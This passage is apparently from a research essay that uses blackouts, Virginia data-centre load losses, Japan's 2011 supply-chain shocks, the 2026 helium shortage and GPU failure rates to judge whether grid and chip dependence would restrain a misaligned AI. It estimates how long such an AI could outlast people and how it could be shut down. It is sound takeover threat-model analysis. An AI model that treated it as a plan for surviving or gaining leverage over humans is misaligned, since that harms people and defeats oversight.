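The Iberian outage came in spring and lasted about ten hours, so it was far less deadly than the one in Texas, which lasted several freezing days. It was also too short to show whether data centres could refuel. Backup diesel usually lasts 24 to 48 hours, according to BeBeez's *Spain and Portugal hit by massive power outage* (2025), so most sites should have had plenty left when the grid returned.

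Nearly all the operators quoted in BeBeez's *How did Iberian operators fare in the great power cut?* (2025) reported no loss of service. One exception was NetActuate, where brief generator trouble in Madrid cut off some customers. Operators have a reason to give good news, but Internet measurements support their accounts. *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage* (Aben and de Kock, 2025) found no significant change in the monitored connections between major networks. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a peer-reviewed study which found that a power failure in one large data centre soon after the blackout disrupted global Internet routing more than the blackout had.

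Users mostly lost the Internet anyway, because home routers had no power and few mobile masts had much backup power. Traffic in Spain fell by 60% at once and was down about 80% within five hours, while in Portugal it fell by half and then was down about 90%. Some customers of a data centre in Valencia couldn't phone it, so they drove there to check on their servers, which were working.

Backup power also made a large difference to phone companies. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, reports that one Portuguese mobile operator did much better than another because its backup was stronger. In Morocco, which kept its electricity, traffic on Orange's network fell sharply 90 minutes after the blackout and stopped about three hours later, according to the Internet Society. Orange blamed its international connections through Spain and Portugal. Battery-powered equipment along the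 route could explain the delay.

### How long people and data centres can last

The table combines the two cases with rough estimates. It assumes the grid stays off, the weather is as cold as it was in Texas, and no fuel arrives.

| Time without the grid | People | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Trains, traffic lights and electric water pumps stop | Batteries take over |
| Minutes | People on home oxygen need a battery or a spare cylinder | Generators restart the cooling, or the site shuts down |
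| 1 to 8 hours | Phone service fades, fridges warm up, and taps fail in buildings that need pumps | Runs on diesel |
| 8 to 24 hours | Unheated homes become dangerous, and some people poison themselves with fumes while trying to keep warm | Sites with the minimum 12 hours of fuel stop |
| 1 to 2 days | More frail people die of cold, and patients miss dialysis | Most sites run out of diesel |
| 3 to 4 days | Hospitals may run short of diesel, but most healthy people still have some food | Only sites with unusually large tanks still run |
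| 7 to 10 days | Many people lack clean water, food and medicine, but most are still alive | The best-stocked sites stop |

Shreedhar and colleagues used the industry standard's 12-hour minimum in their simulation, and the operators in Texas kept at least four times as much. The batteries usually last only minutes, and cooling has to come back just as quickly. Cooling systems can also burst in freezing weather. The Texas Advanced Computing Center kept a pump running to stop the water in its pipes from freezing, while pipes burst in a university building across the street.

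How long people can last without power varies much more. Someone who depends on an oxygen machine may have minutes or hours, and a dialysis patient normally treated three times a week may have two or three days. The Texas Tribune (2021) reports that first responders in Abilene found a 60-year-old man dead at home after his wife said they had been without power for three days. Hospitals have generators, but these need the same diesel as data centres, delivered over the same roads.

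A well-prepared data centre can therefore outlast people who are old, ill or unable to keep warm, but not most healthy adults. If about 18 million Texans lost power and 702 people died, there was roughly one death for every 26,000 people who lost power. People can share blankets, move in with neighbours or leave for somewhere warmer, but a data centre stops completely when it runs out of diesel.

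An AI in a well-stocked data centre would probably have kept running through either failure, which weakens the claim that dependence on the grid would restrain a misaligned AI. Such an AI would have little reason to fear a blackout that it expected people to repair within a day or two, even if it killed hundreds of them. The restraint is much stronger against an attack that would also stop the repairs.

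### A grid with nobody at the controls

No grid operator appears to have tested how long a large grid would run unattended. It would not fail immediately, because much of the work is automatic. As FERC and NERC explain, power plants respond to a change in frequency within seconds, and a central computer then raises or lowers the output of some plants to restore the balance between supply and demand. Control-room staff may have to decide whether to start additional plants or ask customers to use less power.

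ERCOT tries to keep at least 2,300 megawatts in reserve, enough to cover the sudden loss of a nuclear unit and the next-largest unit. On the night of 14 February, Texas lost about 6,000 megawatts of generation in three hours. At that rate, the reserve would have lasted a little over an hour without further help. Automatic equipment would then have started cutting off customers. FERC and NERC say that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

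On a calm day with plenty of power plants running, an unattended grid might last for many hours, perhaps a few days. This is only a guess. It could fail sooner if demand rose in the evening and nobody started enough plants, or if a storm damaged a line. Spain's grid collapsed within half an hour of the last power swings, even though its control rooms were fully staffed. If an unattended grid shut down completely, nobody would be there to perform a black start.

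Grid operators take the risk of losing their staff seriously. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had some control-room workers live on site to keep Covid-19 from emptying the control room. This protects a small group with rare skills, but those workers still need food and people to relieve them, and they cannot repair fallen lines from the control room.

If everyone who maintained the grid suddenly died, as in Heninger's example, a data centre could run until the grid failed, and then for as long as its diesel lasted. For most sites, that would probably be less than a week in total. An AI that needed the grid would therefore have very little time to learn how to run it. Byrnes's AI, with its own solar panels, would not face that deadline.

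## Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026: data centres that leave the grid all at once

Backup power kept most data centres running through the grid failures in Texas and Iberia. But backup power has also put the grid at risk in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, a fault on a single power line made many data centres there switch to backup power at almost the same time. Each event was a load loss, a sudden drop in demand when large users disconnect from the grid.

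The utility Dominion Energy owns the power lines in the area. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states, has to balance supply and demand over the whole region.

### Six faults in 82 seconds

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* is the most detailed account of the 2024 event. NERC does not name the line, but Grid Status' *Byte Blackouts* places it near Fairfax.

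At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, during a thunderstorm, a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Arrestors protect a line by diverting surges into the ground, but this one caused a lasting short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Such equipment normally reconnects a line automatically, because many faults on overhead lines disappear by themselves. This fault remained, so each reconnection fed the short circuit again.

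The equipment at each end of the line tried three times to reconnect it, and both ends made their first attempt at the same moment. Together with the original fault, these attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lowered the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal and lasted no longer than 66 milliseconds. The six dips lasted about a third of a second in total.

During those 82 seconds, about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid, all of it from data centres. NERC slides (Bauer, 2025) show about 60 separate data centre loads at 25 to 30 substations, ranging from 2 to 85 megawatts each. *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts the number of data centres at about 70. They all disconnected themselves, rather than being disconnected by Dominion's equipment.

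### The counter that left on three

In the battery-based designs NERC describes, a data centre's backup supply (UPS) takes over when the voltage dips and returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only briefly. Other sites use a flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts, and they usually stay on diesel until somebody switches them back.

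Some data centres also have a control that counts voltage disturbances. Typically, if it detects three within a minute, it switches the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it manually. This is sensible for the data centre, since repeated dips may mean worse trouble is coming.

In July 2024 the first three voltage dips came within 16 seconds. On the third, about 1,260 megawatts of data centre demand dropped off the grid and did not return for hours. The equipment on the power line and the counters at the data centres had both worked as set. Three dips in quick succession were a normal result of Dominion's settings for the line, but the data centres' owners had set their counters to disconnect when that happened.

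Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, blames a lack of coordination in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. He says data centre companies chose cautious settings when their industry was too small to affect the grid, because losing a rack of servers is far more expensive than switching to a battery. They then copied their designs from one campus to the next, so a single fault could make many sites react together.

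### How a grid can suffer from too little demand

When demand suddenly falls, the turbines in power plants still receive as much steam or water as before. They speed up, and the grid's frequency rises. The voltage rises too, as it did in Spain. If either goes too high, power plants disconnect to avoid damage. If enough plants disconnected, the surplus would become a shortage, and customers would lose power.

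The 2024 event did not come close to this. Frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047, roughly a fifteenth as far as it fell in Texas in 2021, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise the voltage.

A Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2025) describes the event as a near-miss in which PJM and Dominion cut power plant output to avoid cascading outages. NERC says neither frequency nor voltage reached a worrying level, and its measurements support this. But John Moura of NERC told Reuters that the grid was not designed to withstand the loss of 1,500-megawatt data centres, and that at some size such a loss would be too large for the grid to handle without more equipment.

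That size depends on the grid. PJM belongs to a much larger network covering most of eastern North America, so the effect of a surplus is spread across all the power plants on that network. The Texas grid is largely separate, and Blunt and Hiller report that its operator, ERCOT, thinks losing more than about 2,600 megawatts at once would put the whole system at risk. An ERCOT slide published by the CIGRE US National Committee (2025) lists a load loss of about 1,500 megawatts in Texas and one of 321 megawatts in Ireland.

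Savalia points out that some power plants may already be running at their minimum output, so they can't reduce it further when data centres disconnect. A loss of demand that PJM could manage on a hot afternoon might be harder to manage on a mild night, when more plants are close to that minimum.

### Two more events, one of them much larger

On 17 February 2025, another high-voltage line in Virginia malfunctioned and about 40 data centres switched to backup power. Blunt and Hiller say the grid lost less than 2,000 megawatts of demand, and PJM puts the figure at about 1,500. Mike Bryson, who runs PJM's operations, told them the events had caused concern but no emergency. He worried about what would happen if the grid lost 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. PJM lost about 3,800 megawatts less than five months after their article appeared in March 2026.

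Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives preliminary findings from PJM and Dominion. Just before 8 a.m., a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. The sleeve had apparently overheated because somebody had not tightened the bolts on a nearby connection correctly. The rest took less than four minutes:

- **07:56:09:** The line disconnected, reconnected at once and disconnected again.
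- **07:56:25 and 07:56:30:** Each end of the line tried to reconnect and failed.
- **07:56:33:** Data centres using 2,970 megawatts left the grid, and the voltage rose.
- **07:57:25 and 07:57:30:** Each end made a final attempt, then stayed disconnected.
- **07:57:40:** Data centres using another 1,099 megawatts left. A capacitor bank disconnected in the same second.
- **07:57:54 to 07:59:55:** Two more capacitor banks disconnected. Two shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, came into service.

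The two losses add up to more than 3,800 megawatts, possibly because some data centres returned to the grid before others left. Dominion's area lost 22% of its demand within a minute, and PJM as a whole lost just under 4%.

PJM's neighbours absorbed much of the surplus, as the power flowing out of PJM rose from about 2,100 megawatts to 5,300 within half a minute. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. Nearby power plants helped hold down the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Capacitor banks and reactors, switched partly automatically and partly on operators' orders, provided the rest of the voltage control. PJM also told power plants to produce less, and it was back within its permitted limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 the standard allows.

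| | 10 July 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | Lightning arrestor on a 230 kV line | High-voltage line | Conductor on a 230 kV line |
| Data centres that left | About 60 to 70 | About 40 | Not reported |
| Demand lost | 1,500 MW | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | Not reported | 60.092 Hz |
| Return to the grid | After hours, for most | Not reported | Within 30 minutes |

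### Common-mode failure, cascade or both

The 2024 event was a common-mode failure, because many data centres had the same kind of counter and the same voltage dips reached all of them. Nothing suggests that any site disconnected because another had. The failure was unusual in that the backup system in each building worked, but the grid lost demand that operators had expected to continue.

The February 2025 event was probably the same, since the data centres switched at the same time, but Blunt and Hiller do not describe it in enough detail to rule out a chain reaction.

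In July 2026 a common-mode failure was followed by a short cascade. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, the voltage rose because the first data centres had left the grid, and the high voltage then caused others to leave. If the first group had stayed, most of the second would probably have stayed too. But the last two attempts to reconnect the line came only 15 and 10 seconds before the second group left. Each would have caused another voltage dip, so some of the second group may have been reacting to the dips instead.

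Every data centre that disconnects from the grid pushes the voltage up further, so the cascade could in principle continue until none are left. Spain's collapse in 2025 followed the same pattern, but with power plants disconnecting. In Virginia, unlike in Spain, enough equipment responded in time to hold the voltage down, and the cascade stopped after one step.

Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's Operating Committee, compared the data centres to wind and solar plants whose over-sensitive settings had made them disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019. Savalia notes that such plants eventually came under mandatory standards, and expects the same for data centres.

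### NERC's alerts and the rules that followed

Since 2022, NERC (2026) has analysed load losses that planning studies had not predicted. In September 2025 it sent grid companies a "Level 2" alert that recommended practices for large computing loads and asked how the companies were dealing with them. Most lacked adequate procedures. MRO, a regional reliability organisation, says the answers also showed that companies were recording little data on how these loads behave during disturbances.

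NERC followed this on 4 May 2026 with a stronger Level 3 alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies:

1. Collect detailed data on each data centre, including its UPS settings, for computer models of the grid.
2. Use the models to find where a loss of computing demand would make the grid unstable or break planning rules.
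3. Review the studies when a data centre grows, changes its settings or starts doing a different kind of work.
4. Test new sites before they enter service, if possible with the voltage 10% above and below normal.
5. Fix problems on the grid's side that could disconnect data centres after routine faults, and work with owners to make their sites less sensitive.
6. Install devices that record what data centres do during a disturbance.
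7. Set up direct communication with data centres, so that control rooms can give them instructions.

The companies had to answer NERC's questions by 3 August, 12 days after the largest load loss, but faced no penalty if they took none of the actions. For each action, NERC asked how much work it would take and when they planned to make the changes. The possible answers on timing included "Beyond 2028". NERC does not appear to have published a summary of the replies.

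Six days before that event, FERC had ordered NERC to write mandatory rules, with a deadline of 31 December (FERC, 2026, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*). The draft standards passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). In November, NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

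This first set of standards mainly covers the conditions for connecting data centres and the information their owners must provide. It does not specify how large a disturbance data centres must "ride through" without disconnecting. Wharton expects NERC to cover that in 2027.

The standards may also miss some of the sites that cause the problem. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reports that they would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts, connected at 100 kilovolts or more. NERC's earlier draft set the threshold at 20 megawatts. The 60 or so loads that left the grid in July 2024 averaged about 25 megawatts each. The standards would still cover some of them if they belonged to a larger site, but dozens of small data centres with the same settings can together affect the grid as much as one huge one.

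PJM has proposed ride-through rules. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) describes a version that would let a data centre use less grid power during a deep voltage dip, but require it to return to more than 90% of its previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A draft by PJM (2026) gives existing sites until at least November 2027 to comply, or 90 days if PJM finds that they are contributing to problems such as a cascading loss of load. Texas approved similar rules in July 2026, although Egan and Choi note that data centres already operating by November 2025 are exempt.

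The number of dips a site must withstand also matters. Dominion requires large data centres to ride through at least six reconnection attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each, which is almost exactly what happened in July 2024. Another utility, AEP, requires only two. A data centre could meet AEP's rule with a counter that disconnects it from the grid on the third dip.

*Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) lists a version of Dominion's rule, so the rule was in place before the 2026 event and did not prevent it. Older sites may not have had to comply. Savalia says that some installed equipment can't ride through such faults at all, and that staying connected lets a disturbance reach further into the building. Data centre owners would then take on some of the risk that their backup systems currently pass to the grid.

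### Dependence on demand

None of these events required an AI, misaligned or not. An arrestor failed, somebody tightened bolts badly, and engineers had chosen settings that suited their own buildings. NERC and PJM don't say how much of the computing was AI. But AI runs in data centres with the same kinds of backup system, so those data centres can disturb the grid they depend on without any AI intending it.

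The grid therefore depends to some extent on AI computing, as well as supplying it with power. A grid can run without using AI, but while data centres are connected, its operators count on them to keep drawing power. In the worked model, switching off all AI did no harm if no infrastructure needed it to function. On a real grid, a sudden switch-off could still cause a load loss. Northern Virginia's two main clusters of data centres have peak demands of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts. If both disconnected at their peaks, the grid would lose about 6,400 megawatts of demand, far more than in July 2026. If data centres had to be cut off to stop an AI, it would be better to disconnect them in stages, if there was time.

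The data centres' computers kept running on backup power through all three events. Outside the data centres, Spotlight PA (2026) cites a Reuters report that voltage disturbances in July 2026 reached Chicago, and *Collapsed power line reveals a growing AI data centre problem* (Sizov, 2026) reports that lights flickered across the region. If the grid had collapsed, most homes would have lost power at once, while data centres already on their generators would probably have had enough diesel for a day or more.

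That advantage would not last without staff. A data centre that leaves the grid on the third dip stays on its generators until somebody switches it back, even if the grid is working. If everyone who maintained the site had died, an ordinary thunderstorm could move it onto diesel, and it would shut down when the fuel ran out. An AI could avoid this only if it could operate the switches itself.

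## Japan's 2011 earthquake and the supply of AI chips

A data centre that loses grid power can run for a few days on diesel, but if it stopped receiving new chips, it could keep using the ones it has. How long it could operate after a disruption elsewhere depends on how fast the disruption reaches the chip factories and how fast chips wear out afterwards. Some of the best evidence on how disruptions spread comes from the earthquake and tsunami that struck north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 and caused the Fukushima nuclear accident.

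More than 19,000 people died. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, yet the country's industrial production was 13.4% lower in April than a year earlier.

### Following the damage from firm to firm

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the damage through the records of a Japanese credit agency. The agency covers about half of the country's firms and asks each one to name its suppliers and customers. A firm can name only 24 of each, so the researchers counted a link between two firms if either one reported it. The average firm had about five suppliers, while some of the largest companies had thousands.

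The researchers found 20,861 firms in the disaster area and sorted the rest of Japan's firms by how many supply links separated them from it. A direct customer of a damaged firm is one link away, and that customer's customers are two links away. The comparison group was firms at least five links away. The researchers compared sales growth among firms in the same industry and prefecture, and they excluded the four worst-hit prefectures to avoid mistaking the effects of broken roads for those of missing supplies.

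The table gives the number of percentage points by which sales growth in the following year fell short of the comparison group's.

| Links from the disaster area | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Sales at firms inside the disaster area grew 3.3 percentage points more slowly than sales at firms outside the four prefectures. The comparison groups differ, but buying from a damaged firm seems to have hurt a firm's sales about as much as being in the disaster area.

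Power shortages might have caused the same pattern, since several power stations in the east were offline for months. Western Japan's grid runs at a different frequency and can exchange little power with the east, so the west kept its normal supply. Carvalho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they looked only at western firms. They found almost no effect when they replaced the real supply links with random ones.

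The disaster cut Japan's growth by an estimated 0.47 percentage points, based on a model of the economy. Growth had averaged 0.6% a year over the previous decade. In the model, the loss would have been 0.21 points without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of Japan, so those links accounted for more than half of the damage.

### Why one missing part can stop a factory

*Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes* (Inoue and Todo, 2018) simulates the same disaster day by day, with 887,715 firms and 3.2 million supply links. It can therefore show how many days a disruption takes to reach a firm, which annual sales figures can't. Firms in the model keep a stock of each input, nine days' worth on average, and a firm's output is limited by its scarcest input.

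Suppose a factory makes pumps from motors, casings and seals. If it has only 20% of the seals it needs, it can make only 20% of its pumps, even with enough motors and casings. The shortage then spreads to its customers, who can't get enough pumps, and to the makers of motors and casings, who lose orders even though nothing is wrong at their own plants.

If the factory could buy the same seals from another supplier, the damage might stop there. The link between a customer and a supplier it cannot replace is much like a dependency link in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, except that the customer's stock delays the failure. *Propagation of negative shocks across nation-wide firm networks*, a 2019 paper by Inoue and Todo, found that disruptions spread much faster when firms had trouble replacing damaged suppliers.

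In the 2018 simulation, the damage had spread across Japan by day 15. The direct damage alone, left unrepaired, would have cost 628 billion yen over a year. The simulated total was 11,443 billion yen, about 18 times as much, even though simulated firms repaired half of the direct damage in roughly a month. When the simulation left out repairs, national output fell almost to zero.

The simulated loss is about 2.3% of Japan's annual output, roughly five times the estimate of Carvalho and colleagues. It is probably too high. Inoue and Todo chose the size of firms' inventories and the speed of repair to match figures for industrial production, and they warn that factories suffer more from missing supplies than the rest of the economy does. Those figures also include the effects of power shortages, which the simulation leaves out. The simulation also doesn't let firms find new suppliers, though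 real firms had a year to look for them.

Inoue and Todo also removed 7,332 firms one at a time, with no repairs. In 87% of cases the country lost less than a thousandth of a percent of its output, because customers already bought the same kind of product from other firms. But for about one firm in ten, the loss was more than 10%. The effect of losing a chip supplier therefore depends heavily on whether its customers have another source.

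Estimates of how far a disruption spreads also depend on how precisely the model defines products. *Disruption Risk Evaluation on a Large-scale Production Network with Establishments and Products* (Inoue and Todo, 2024) modeled Japanese manufacturing using 2,396 products instead of 595 broad industries. Disruptions spread further in the more detailed model because two factories in the same industry may make products that can't replace each other. For example, a maker of car chips can't quickly start supplying AI processors.

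### Where AI chips come from

AI chips go through a long series of steps, and a few companies or places dominate most of them.

| Step | What it provides | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Wafers | Discs of very pure silicon | Japan, where two companies make about half |
| Lithography | Machines that print the finest patterns | The Netherlands, where ASML is the only maker |
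| Fabrication | Processors | Taiwan, where TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones |
| Memory | Chips that feed data to the processor | South Korea |
| Packaging | Processor and memory joined in one unit | Taiwan, mostly TSMC |

The Deep Dive's *Qatar Shutdown Threatens A Third Of Global Helium Supply* puts South Korea's share of the world's memory chips at about two-thirds.

An AI chip needs every one of these steps, so the scarcest one limits how many chips anyone can make. If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped, most production of advanced processors would stop that day, but chipmakers could keep using their existing machines after a shutdown at ASML until they needed its spare parts or engineers. Taiwan dominates both fabrication and packaging, so one large earthquake there could cause a common-mode failure that interrupts both.

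In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded Spruce Pine and halted quartz mining, the first step in the supply chain. One of the two mining companies restarted within about two weeks, and chip production continued. The interruption was too short to show much about the effects of a long one. In 2026, chipmakers faced a disruption that lasted months.

### The helium shortage of 2026

Chip factories use helium to cool wafers. Natural gas plants produce it as a by-product, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium in 2025. On 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex. The Tom's Hardware article *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Qatar's state energy company halted production there two days later. The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf.

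Asia's chipmakers looked badly exposed to the helium shutdown in Qatar. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea had bought 64.7% of its helium there. TrendForce (2026) reported that prices for immediate delivery rose by 40% to 100% within weeks. Tom's Hardware expected the shortage to affect chip factories within weeks, and the headline of EMSNow's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock* suggested it would happen even sooner.

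The predicted halt did not happen. The chipmakers SK hynix and TSMC had said early on that they expected little trouble. About ten weeks into the shortage, TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* found that the shortage had barely affected costs. In November, with about 30% of world supply still missing, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quoted a chemist who had not heard of any chip plant closing. She might not have heard about smaller cuts in output, but large ones would have been hard to hide while demand for chips was so high.

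Helium is very hard to replace. Neon could do the same job in a chip factory, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much. Chipmakers instead got helium from elsewhere. By July the United States had become the largest source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). Samsung and SK hynix also signed long-term supply agreements, according to TrendForce.

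Recycling also helped. TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights, so a stock that would last one month without recycling would last five to ten months with it, ignoring what boils off in storage.

Chipmakers might not manage as well next time. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July. *China's temporary helium export ban* (Hsiao, 2026) interprets China's decision as a sign that Beijing expected the shortage to last. If the United States had also banned exports, Taiwan would have lost its new main supplier. The US government sold the last of its own helium reserve in 2024. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) quotes an energy official who said helium "could be a single point of failure".

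Hospitals also need helium, which they use in MRI scanners. When supplies are short, chipmakers may be able to pay more than hospitals, particularly while AI companies are buying every chip that can be made. A shortage could then delay medical scans while AI data centres kept receiving new hardware. None of the reports on the shortage describe this happening, and hospitals can modify scanners to recycle their helium.

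### How long the existing chips would last

If chip production did stop, data centres would still receive new chips for a while, because an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, and packaging and delivery add more time. Once those deliveries ended, the number of working chips would only fall.

If a constant share of the working chips fails each year, the number left after t years is

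N(t) = N(0)e^(−rt),

where N(0) is the number at the start and r is the yearly failure rate. Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024 gives one estimate of r. The company used 16,384 GPUs, and over 54 days faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every one of those faults had destroyed a GPU, 1.3% would have gone in 54 days, or about 9% a year. With r = 0.09, the share left after five years is e^(−0.45), or 64%.

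Other clusters have very different failure rates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs that ran for 56.6 hours between failures at best. That is about 155 failures a year, or one for every 19 GPUs. IBM had a far worse failure rate of 2% to 5% a month.

| Failure rate | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year (3,000-GPU cluster) | 95% | 77% | 60% |
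| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 91% | 64% | 41% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

All of these rates probably overstate how many chips would be lost for good, because they count faults that a restart or a repair might fix. The difference can be large. Meta trained its older OPT-175B model on 992 GPUs and had to restart more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours. If each restart had meant a dead GPU, a tenth of the GPUs would have been lost in two months.

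*ReviveMoE* cites a report that dealing with failures took up 56% of OPT-175B's training time. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so an AI that couldn't get new chips might have to stop training large successors years before it had trouble running.

Data centres can cover some failures with spare machines. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of GPU errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer. The paper estimated that larger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cover failures. If 9% of chips were lost each year and none were replaced, that margin would last about six months to two years. After that, the AI would have to do less work or find ways to do the same work with fewer chips.

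### What could change the estimate

The formula assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. Most machines eventually wear out, and few AI chips have been in use long enough to show when wear begins to cause more failures. If the failure rate began at 9% a year and doubled every three years, 43% of the chips would be left after five years and 3% after ten. Heninger's figure of five to seven years for a GPU's working life would then be roughly right.

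Newer chips may also fail more often than older ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that Nvidia's H100 has memory errors more than three times as often as the older A100. But Cui found that memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU, so more frequent memory errors might not shorten a chip's life much.

An AI could slow the losses by using fewer chips. If it ran a tenth of them and kept the rest switched off as spares, a loss rate of 9% a year would use up 0.9% of the original number annually, and the spares would last a century. In practice, parts also deteriorate in storage, and something else would break before then. But even an AI that ran half of its chips at a time would have enough for about 11 years. Running chips below full power should also help, because it would keep them cooler.

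Someone also has to move working GPUs between servers. Data centres typically put eight GPUs in each server. At a failure rate of 9% a year, only about half of the servers would still have all eight working after one year, and 3% after five. Software can often work around a dead GPU, but some jobs need a complete server. If a technician moved working GPUs from damaged servers into others, nearly 64% of the servers could be complete after five years. Without technicians, the AI would need robots to do this.

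Network equipment appears to last longer than GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites data from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.051% of the switches that connect servers crashed or had critical errors each month. Even if every such fault were permanent, only 3% of the switches would fail in five years. The cables and ports between servers and switches failed at a similar rate. Alibaba connects each server to two switches because one dead switch could otherwise cut off many servers at once.

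Cooling is a much more urgent problem. A cooling failure can stop a whole building, as it did at CME's data centre in 2025, whereas the AI loses only one chip when a GPU fails. If only the supply of chips stopped, technicians could still maintain the pumps and chillers. If the technicians were gone too, many data centres would probably overheat within a year, while most of their chips still worked.

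### What people would lose in the meantime

A halt in chip production would also be slow to harm people, since the chips already in hospitals, cars and farms would keep working. The harm would begin when something broke and nobody could replace it.

Hospitals would probably suffer first. A hospital that loses one in ten of its patient monitors each year could manage for months by sharing the others and buying used ones. But it can't always move a patient to a working machine as an AI can move a computing job to another server. Some patients might die for lack of equipment in the first year, while more than 90% of the world's AI chips were still running.

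Car factories would stop sooner, but with less danger to people. According to press reports cited in research on the 2011 earthquake, one global carmaker had to delay two new models within weeks. In 2021, a shortage of mostly cheap, ordinary chips prevented carmakers from building millions of vehicles. People kept driving their old cars, and ambulances still ran, but some of these vehicles would stop running after several years without chips for repairs.

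Food would be safer still at first, because crops and livestock don't need a steady supply of new chips. The risk comes from the tractors, refrigerated warehouses and delivery lorries that farmers and shops rely on. Food in a cold store can spoil within days if the controller fails, although the owner could switch the cooling on and off by hand. Widespread food shortages would probably take years to develop, which would give people time to go back to simpler machines.

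The power grid also needs chips, because engineers have to replace its protective relays and control computers as these fail. The blackouts in Texas and Spain showed how much depends on that equipment. A ten-year halt in chip production might therefore cut off an AI's electricity before the AI ran out of GPUs. But engineers could build many of these devices with older kinds of chips, which more factories can make, so they would have a better chance of restarting that supply than of replacing TSMC's.

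An event that stops chip factories may harm people in other ways long before the chips run out. The attack on Ras Laffan halted production of natural gas as well as helium, and the 2011 earthquake killed thousands of people before any factory elsewhere ran short of parts. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could both stop chip production and harm people, while an AI might keep running on its existing hardware.

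A halt in chip production would affect an AI that wanted to grow much sooner than one that only wanted to survive. The IEA expects data centres to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If the number of AI chips grew only that fast, an AI that received no new chips for five years and lost 36% of those it had would end up with about a third of the number it might have expected. That could deter a far-sighted AI from wrecking the chip industry.

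Chip makers could limit how powerful a rogue AI became by refusing to supply it, but an AI that lost 9% of its chips a year would still have half of them nearly eight years later. Most data centres would stop within about two days without electricity.

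## Cloud and software outages, 2024 to 2026: what people lose when computing stops

Cutting power to data centres would stop an AI much sooner than cutting off its chip supply, but it would also stop everything else those data centres do. How much people would lose is hard to measure directly. Some of the best evidence comes from accidents in which a cloud company or software supplier failed and its customers had to manage without it for hours or days.

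### One blank entry at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies from groups of data centres called regions. Its most popular region is in northern Virginia, according to InfoQ (2025), and on 20 October 2025 an outage there affected most of its services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened over the next 14 and a half hours. The summary uses Pacific time, which is three hours behind Virginia.

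The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their own work. To connect to DynamoDB, a computer first looks up its address in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses. AWS constantly adds and removes machines, so software keeps the addresses up to date. One program writes plans that list the current addresses, and three copies of another program apply them. AWS runs the copies in separate locations so that updates continue if one fails.

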